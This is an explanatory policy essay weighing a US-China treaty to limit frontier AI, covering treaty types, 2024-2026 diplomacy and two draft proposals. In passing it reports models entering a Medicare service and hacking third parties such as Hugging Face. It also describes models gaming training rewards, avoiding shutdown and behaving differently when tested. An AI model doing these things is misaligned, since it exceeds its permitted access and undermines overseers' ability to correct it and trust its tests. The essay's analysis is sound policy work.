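# Would an International AI Treaty Serve American Interests? The Arguments For and Against

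## What an AI treaty would be, and what Washington has agreed to so far

An AI treaty, as debated in Washington, would be a binding agreement between governments to limit the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such treaty exists. Proposals centre on the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems, and a limit that left either country free would achieve little. An American president considering a treaty has to judge whether the country would be safer and stronger with it or without it. A treaty would constrain China as well as the United States, but China might cheat, and unlimited development has dangers of its own. The national interest includes both the survival and physical security of Americans and the country's power relative to its rivals. Security and power can conflict, and much of the disagreement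 over a treaty is about which one is in more danger.

### The main terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, at enormous cost, and a model considered frontier one year is ordinary the next.

Much of that cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Proposals to limit AI are usually based on compute because inspectors can in principle find chips and power lines, while there is no agreed measure of how capable a model is.

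Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, much more broadly. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. An American official who talks about the risks of SI may therefore mean a chatbot, a military planning tool or a machine cleverer than any human. The spelling is only a slight guide to the meaning, because the White House writes two words but newspapers quoting its officials sometimes print one.

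Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Smaller failures already happen. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such an episode is not loss of control as long as the developer can still stop the system. Supporters of a treaty fear a far more capable system that nobody can stop, which would endanger Americans whether a company in California or Hangzhou built it.

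Governments want frontier AI for reasons well beyond the software market. A model that is good at code can find vulnerabilities in an enemy's computer networks or fix them at home. Models can also speed up weapons design, intelligence analysis and logistics. They do some of the research that produces better models, so an early advantage may compound, though researchers disagree about how strongly. The administration's strategy starts from economics. Its premise, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits for decades.

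Officials have begun to treat some models almost like weapons. The Wilson Center's review reports, citing people involved in the discussions, that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March 2026 that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon." In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the developer's controls, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system. A government that sees AI this way will be reluctant to build less of it, but it also has a strong reason to want its rival to build less, which makes a bargain conceivable.

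### From a hotline to a halt

The least that Washington and Beijing could agree on is a hotline for incidents. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power utility without being told to, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. A hotline would let them ask. Neither side would have to give up any capability, but each would have to admit embarrassing failures quickly, and the hotline would work only if the two had agreed beforehand on what to report.

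Shared testing practices would go somewhat further. Developers and government institutes test models before release to learn, for instance, whether a model would help an amateur carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The two countries could compare methods, or even adopt common ones, while each still decided for itself whether to release a model. But a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal a fair amount about how to produce it. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, and warned that distrust could hold back progress.

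A ban on one use would restrict what governments do with AI. The standard example is a rule that AI must never make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Both governments have their own reasons to obey such a rule, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. This self-interest matters because outsiders could hardly check compliance. Satellite images can't show whether a command system waits for a human decision. The ban also wouldn't limit development, so a country could obey it and still train the most powerful military model in the world.

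In a verified slowdown, the parties would limit AI development itself by capping something that drives progress, most likely compute. Each would let the other verify its compliance, which could include declarations of where the chips are, visits by inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres.

The most ambitious version is a halt, in which the parties would stop training models beyond some level of capability or compute, either indefinitely or until they were satisfied that they could continue safely. One secret project could undo a halt, so it would need very strict verification. The parties would also need a way to deal with countries that had not joined.

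The important difference among these agreements is whether they limit what a country can build. Hotlines, testing exchanges and single-use bans leave each country free to build whatever it can, but verified slowdowns and halts do not. Americans disagree mostly about whether slowdowns and halts would serve the national interest.

### Treaty, executive agreement or statement

In international law, almost any written agreement that countries intend to be binding is a treaty. In American constitutional practice, the term covers only agreements the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend.

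An executive agreement also binds the country internationally, but it avoids the two-thirds vote. Congress approves some of these agreements by simple majorities in both houses. The president makes others alone, using powers provided by the Constitution or an earlier law. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, took effect on signature. In 1972 President Nixon signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day. He sent the treaty limiting missile defences to the Senate, and the interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers to both houses for a majority vote.

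A president would probably struggle to impose an AI slowdown by signing an agreement on his own. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. Whether a frontier model counts as an armament is an open question, but an administration that describes AI as decisive for national security would find it hard to argue that it does not.

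Private companies build American frontier AI, so the government would also need authority under domestic law to make them stop a training run or admit foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem. After the Senate consented to it in April 1997, Congress had to pass a separate act in 1998 to bring private chemical plants under the inspection regime. An AI treaty with real limits would therefore probably need both the Senate's consent and a separate act of Congress.

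A non-binding statement creates no legal obligation. Leaders can make one quickly, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. Such statements are still of some use, because each side's officials and generals learn what the other side expects, and a government that openly breaks one suffers some embarrassment. Everything Washington and Beijing have announced on AI so far appears to be non-binding or close to it.

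### The official record, 2024 to December 2026

The Biden administration opened government talks with China on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The firmest result of that period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, though it was only one sentence long and included no way to verify compliance.

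Trump's second administration initially turned away from this sort of diplomacy. At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened with the statement that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

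The diplomacy that followed from the plan has focused largely on exporting American technology and gathering partners. For example, the Wilson Center notes that 35 countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" at the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains. According to the same review, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, has published evaluations of several Chinese models. That work is more relevant to talks with China because it would give American officials some experience to bring to an exchange about testing.

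AI came back into the leaders' meetings in 2026, when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". An assessment from Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less positive, noting that the new Board of Trade appeared to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which excluded AI and advanced chips, along with Taiwan and military technology.

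The first AI session under Trump took place that September, during the eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first under that mechanism, but the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led on the subject for Washington, used the pre-summit talks to press for an incident channel. On the public evidence, finance and trade officials have been doing most of this work, rather than the people who would normally negotiate arms control.

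Xi then came to Washington. On 24 September, hours before their meeting, Trump said of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He also said that China took the same position and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) carries the Associated Press report of these remarks. Xi's position was evidently not quite the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs.

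The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

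The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. For example, officials would have no public criteria for deciding whether to use the channel if a model ended up in a Chinese service, as the OpenAI model did in the Medicare service. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack, which a hotline is meant to prevent.

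The two governments also described the dialogue differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They differed more over where it might lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A treaty between the two countries alone would avoid the UN question, but Kratsios's objection to schemes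 of control could easily extend to such a treaty.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Among the possible kinds of agreement, the most ambitious on his agenda was shared testing practice. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these specific areas.

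Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This is broader than the Lima sentence, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a television interview, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not explain what makes a military action "major" or how much a human must do to be "involved". The Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to keep AI always under human control, but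 it mentions no military understanding. Xi may well have agreed to one, but Beijing has not endorsed it in that text the way it endorsed the Lima sentence.

Trump's own statements that day were mixed. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least some minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance also reported him saying that he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress SI and would not allow them. The statements are compatible if "guardrails" means human control over weapons and "regulations" means rules for AI companies. On that reading, though, a verified slowdown would be among the regulations Trump opposes.

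Nothing that Trump and Xi have announced limits the size of a training run, the number of data centres or the abilities of a model. Either country could keep every promise made so far and still build superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, as fast as it can. The competition has not eased either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, and in his CNBC interview Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

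It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed the subject two days later, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interview mentions a session between officials.

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Reuters report in AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but not AI, as likely topics for that meeting. The wider summit is unlikely to produce an AI agreement. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and as early as July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the agenda and was presenting the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

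## Why supporters say a treaty would serve American interests

Supporters of a treaty think Americans are less safe when nothing limits what the United States and China can build. Their case doesn't depend on goodwill towards China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers to a country that races for superintelligence: it may lose, it may provoke a war, or it may win and build something nobody controls.

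### Losing the race

Rendall and colleagues say little about the first danger except that at most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. On its own, this is a weak argument for a treaty, because a country that might lose could simply try harder to win. It supports a treaty only if racing makes losing more likely.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) gives a reason to think that racing could turn China from a half-committed competitor into a determined one. China has plenty of skilled engineers but lacks compute. In April 2025 its leaders did not yet seem to see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. If American conduct changed their minds, Beijing could push to build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could, because China is better at expanding its energy supply.

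Eighteen months later, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They found none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they noted that the US government had let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Some of this is dated, since the Commerce Department tightened access to chips again in November. Public behaviour is also poor evidence of what a government might be doing in secret.

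### Provoking a war

The second danger is preventive war, which a government may start because it expects to become weaker. Suppose Chinese leaders thought they had an even chance of holding their own in a conflict this year, and almost none once the United States had superintelligence. Fighting now could look better than waiting, even if they would much rather not fight at all. An American promise not to exploit the advantage wouldn't reassure them much, because nothing would hold a future president to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers preventive war particularly plausible when a country cannot make that promise credible.

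*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. That would mean either that the Chinese Communist Party had fallen or that China was no longer a great power.

Governments would also find it hard to tell who was ahead. They can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no similar way to measure AI capability, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage adds that the Cold War became fairly stable only after long work on strategy and diplomacy. The balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Taiwan, which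 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the obvious place for such a crisis.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not stop an AI programme, and that bombing a nuclear power's data centres is hard to imagine. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans succeed first, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case an attack would undermine its own plan. Rendall and colleagues reply that during the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power.

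James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, goes further in the same volume, arguing that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence at all. A disarming first strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys or hide weapons in new places. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a country could smuggle a bomb in, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon cites North Korea, which the United States still can't safely invade despite having thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy.

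If Fearon is right, Beijing has less reason to strike and Washington has less reason to fear coming second. That weakens the case for racing at least as much as the case for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that humans guessing at the military powers of superintelligence may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a weak answer because it could support almost any prediction. Their better reply is that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon himself expects that countries worried about their deterrents would build more weapons, and that this would carry its own dangers. His argument makes a planned preventive war look unlikely, but it is weaker against a war started in panic. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems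 might themselves become a threat.

### Losing control

The third danger comes from how developers train models. They reward behaviour that looks right, so a model may learn to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't be sure which one the model has learned. Whatever its goal, the model could pursue it more effectively by gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. A system far cleverer than its developers might therefore resist them without any hostility, and harm people as a by-product.

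Racing leaves less time to prevent this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails one. When several competitors are racing, the least careful one may determine the outcome for everyone.

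Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that a comfortable lead makes safety possible because the leader can use some of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead. They add that it also assumes Washington would use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

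Brundage's chapter for Kreps and colleagues offers some evidence that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Some companies used to hold models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. But much of this pressure comes from other American companies, and a treaty would relieve it only if it limited all of them too.

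Incidents in 2026 have made loss of control easier to picture. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In one case, an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

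In November Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

The July incidents show that frontier models can attack outside systems without their developers intending it or managing to prevent it. The developers could still stop the models, so the incidents were not loss of control, and they do not establish how likely a takeover is. Christiano's warning is an expert's judgement about where current training methods lead, and other experts disagree. Reassuring test results may be unreliable because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

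This is enough for a president to treat loss of control as a security problem, but it doesn't by itself show that a treaty is needed, because the companies involved were American and the US government could regulate them without China's agreement.

### What coming first would be worth

People who favour racing often accept some of these risks because they expect the winner to gain enough superiority to dominate the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is supposed to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They doubt that building AGI first would bring this advantage.

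One reason is that AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive. A country with AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 and still have no great advantage over one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead, and its rival could do a lot to prevent that. It could steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced government hackers. The rival could also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, a method known as distillation. If it grew desperate, it could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

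The main objection is that progress might suddenly accelerate. If AI sped up AI research, and the better AI that resulted sped it up further, a lead of a few months could become a gap that no follower could close.

Sceptics expect more obstacles. Brundage and Werner note that ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. According to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony without a breakthrough that the leader can defend.

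Rendall and colleagues accept that the speed of a takeoff is highly uncertain, but they think its early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. The Center for American Progress reports that a leading lab has also said models are beginning to automate the development of their successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that even if a takeoff is likely, it would not justify racing, because a country can dominate others with AI only if it controls the AI, and control is most likely to fail when progress is sudden.

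Slow AI progress would also weaken the case for a treaty, since a cap adopted years too early would give up economic growth for little extra safety. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* therefore proposes a conditional treaty that would limit development only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, was close. This would reduce the risk of acting too early, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on how to recognise such a threat, and in a fast takeoff they might recognise it too late.

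Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument in numbers. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In that model, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would lead to domination. They raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might ease tensions. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, but prefers to race if it expects the other to race.

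Only the order of the scores matters, according to the paper. But that order depends on the increase from 3 to 5. Without it, a country whose rival held back would do just as well by racing, and racing would be safer if the country had misjudged its rival. The argument therefore depends on cooperation being workable.

The authors think cooperation is feasible because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control while they were rivals, and the large computing clusters behind frontier AI are relatively easy to monitor. Severe economic sanctions could punish cheating, although they admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will, but they argue that nobody can be certain and that American restraint would make Chinese racing less likely. They may be right, but a president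 would have to act without knowing, and if China raced anyway, the United States would get the worst score in their table.

The other alternative Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that each power should threaten to disable any rival project aimed at superintelligence, with covert sabotage or cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Such threats could allow time for safety research and negotiation. However, better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If the projects also became hard to hack, missiles would be the only option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that governments should pursue cooperation with determination, and leave open whether they should also pursue deterrence.

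Writing with Rendall a year later, the same two authors were cautious about treaties that cap AI capability. They question whether the parties could verify a cap and would accept the monitoring, and they expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research. They also think the United States should share its safety methods without waiting for a deal, as it once told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their three dangers are therefore a strong reason not to race, but a weaker reason to adopt a binding limit.

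### Bargaining while ahead

Conservative supporters base their case on American strength. Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, addressed Trump as a dealmaker in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He proposed that the United States compete hard in ordinary AI, from drug discovery to drone warfare, and strike a deal with China under which nobody builds superintelligence. The threat of cyberattacks on offending data centres would enforce the deal. Before Xi's visit in September, the Washington Examiner article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" that would end reckless competition.

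Brundage and Werner argue that the United States should negotiate before Beijing fully mobilises its industry. China wants American chips and chip-making tools, which Washington can offer or withhold, but that leverage shrinks as China learns to do without them. In their view, export controls have slowed China down but can't keep it from building very powerful AI. They also think Trump is well placed to negotiate, since he bargains over interests and cares less than his predecessors about defending a liberal international order, which has long caused friction with Beijing.

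A treaty might not require China to give up much. Patrick Dugan, an AI researcher who calls for a "Big Beautiful Treaty" in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How* (2026), argues that the Communist Party values order above all. He says the Party doesn't want superintelligence and only fears needing it to compete.

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, offers first-hand evidence that American pressure on China works. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall during the Beijing summit in May, he wrote that the 2024 Geneva talks had produced nothing because Washington had no leverage. He had recently met Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI labs, who complained about export controls, limits on renting chips remotely and the blacklisting of companies, and then asked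 to talk about managing risk.

Beall wants much less than a treaty, though. He proposes a "competition floor". Below it, the two governments would coordinate on the weaponisation of AI and on runaway systems. Above it, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. For the summit, he asked only for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side with the power to build on it. The dialogue and incident channel announced in September come fairly close to what he asked for.

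The timing argument holds only if the American lead is large enough to win concessions and likely to shrink. If the lead were going to grow, Washington would do better to wait. Even people who want a deal disagree about how strong Trump's bargaining position was in May. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), which called for a framework on military AI, described him as arriving with "diminished leverage."

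China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* sets three conditions for this kind of economic pressure. The target must need the product more than the country withholding it does, have nowhere else to buy it, and be able to accept the concession demanded. No amount of economic pressure will make a government give up something it considers vital to its survival. A modest safety deal could meet the last condition, but a permanent halt to superintelligence would meet it only if Dugan is right about Beijing.

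Washington would also have to decide what it was willing to trade. Under Beall's plan, export controls would tighten whatever China agreed to, so China would gain only its own safety. Some Chinese officials may also suspect a trap. When Beall mentioned to one of his counterparts how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

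The other conservative argument is that American regulation falls mainly on American companies. In 2026 the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress, it exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from its framework for frontier AI. Chinese companies kept working while their American competitors faced these restrictions.

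In September, Bessent gave the usual reason for not pausing: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Supporters of a treaty accept his reasoning and conclude that China has to pause too. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* relays the argument that if the United States wants to be as careful as the dangers warrant, it needs either a treaty with China that it can verify and enforce, or some way to disrupt China's AI development.

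China may have its own reasons to accept a treaty. The Center for American Progress suggests the Chinese Communist Party probably trusts its control over Chinese labs and worries more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. A treaty would give Beijing some say over such a company. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that Americans would obey the rules, while the Party would make sure China did not. If the United States could not detect this cheating, a treaty would restrain China no more than an American law does.

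## What the proposed treaties would require of the United States

Most calls for a treaty leave its terms vague, but two American research nonprofits have written proposals detailed enough to show what the United States would give up and what it would get in return. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft agreement to halt AI progress for as long as safety requires. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, published "Plan A", in which the United States and China keep building more capable AI, but slowly and at the same pace.

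### A halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order only required companies to report a run. DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train R1, and OpenAI used about five times the limit for gpt-oss-120B, and neither model was quite at the frontier. No American company could train a successor to its flagship model with its current methods. The limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and the parties could change it later.

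A limit on compute wouldn't be effective for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. The draft cites an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

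The draft therefore also bans research on algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work they want to stop. Many of those people are in the United States, and the government would have to make part of their jobs illegal. Scher and colleagues point out that it already restricts the publication of nuclear research. A ban on a branch of computer science would probably still face a First Amendment challenge.

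The United States would also have to find the country's AI chips and move them to places where inspectors could watch them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Many universities and start-ups would be over that limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. As the draft's main concession to the economy, the chips could keep running and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But keeping the chips would also let a country that broke the agreement move much faster than if the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories, which might take a decade or more to rebuild.

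The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. While they were the only members, neither could presumably loosen the terms without the other, so an American president who thought the halt had gone on too long would have to get China's consent or withdraw.

Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They could respond to refusals with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway,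 members could disrupt the project. The United States would be one of the two countries expected to do this, conceivably against an ally.

The parties would phase in these obligations, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding ones as political support grew, as states often have in arms control. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September could count as a very modest first step.

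The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it, including several years of success in solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make an AI's goals match what people want. They would also want experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. This could take decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

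The authors acknowledge that their agreement would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities, and expose sensitive information to inspectors, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

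The United States wouldn't immediately lose its lead, since American companies would keep their existing models. But much of the value of being six months ahead is the chance to reach the next level first, and nobody would be allowed to reach it. In exchange, Washington would get the right to inspect Chinese data centres and some assurance that no one, including China, was building a system that could escape control. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these concessions, and many experts put the chance at around that level. A president who thought it was closer to one in ten thousand would see them as a very large sacrifice, and the paper offers only a brief case for why alignment is hard.

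The draft was also written for the models of 2025. It lets them keep running on the assumption that none could yet cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, it says, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which would be more invasive. Models have since begun to help build their successors, so an agreement negotiated in 2027 would probably have to require more of Americans than the published text does.

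### A shared slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story. Its six authors think most AI policies seem workable only until someone tries to describe them succeeding, so they tested their own that way. They call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. They have some audience in Washington. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance read AI 2027, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September.

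In the story, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. For about a year they stop all new training, while each declares its chips and lets the other inspect its data centres. Existing models stay in use. Most of the world joins before the year ends, forming a group called the Consortium.

Training restarts in 2030, the year superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. From then on, a ceiling limits how capable a model may be. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries raise this ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still build and sell the models. By 2035 AI equals the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses there. For the next five years, people use these heavily guarded systems to work out how to make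 more intelligent AI safe. Progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

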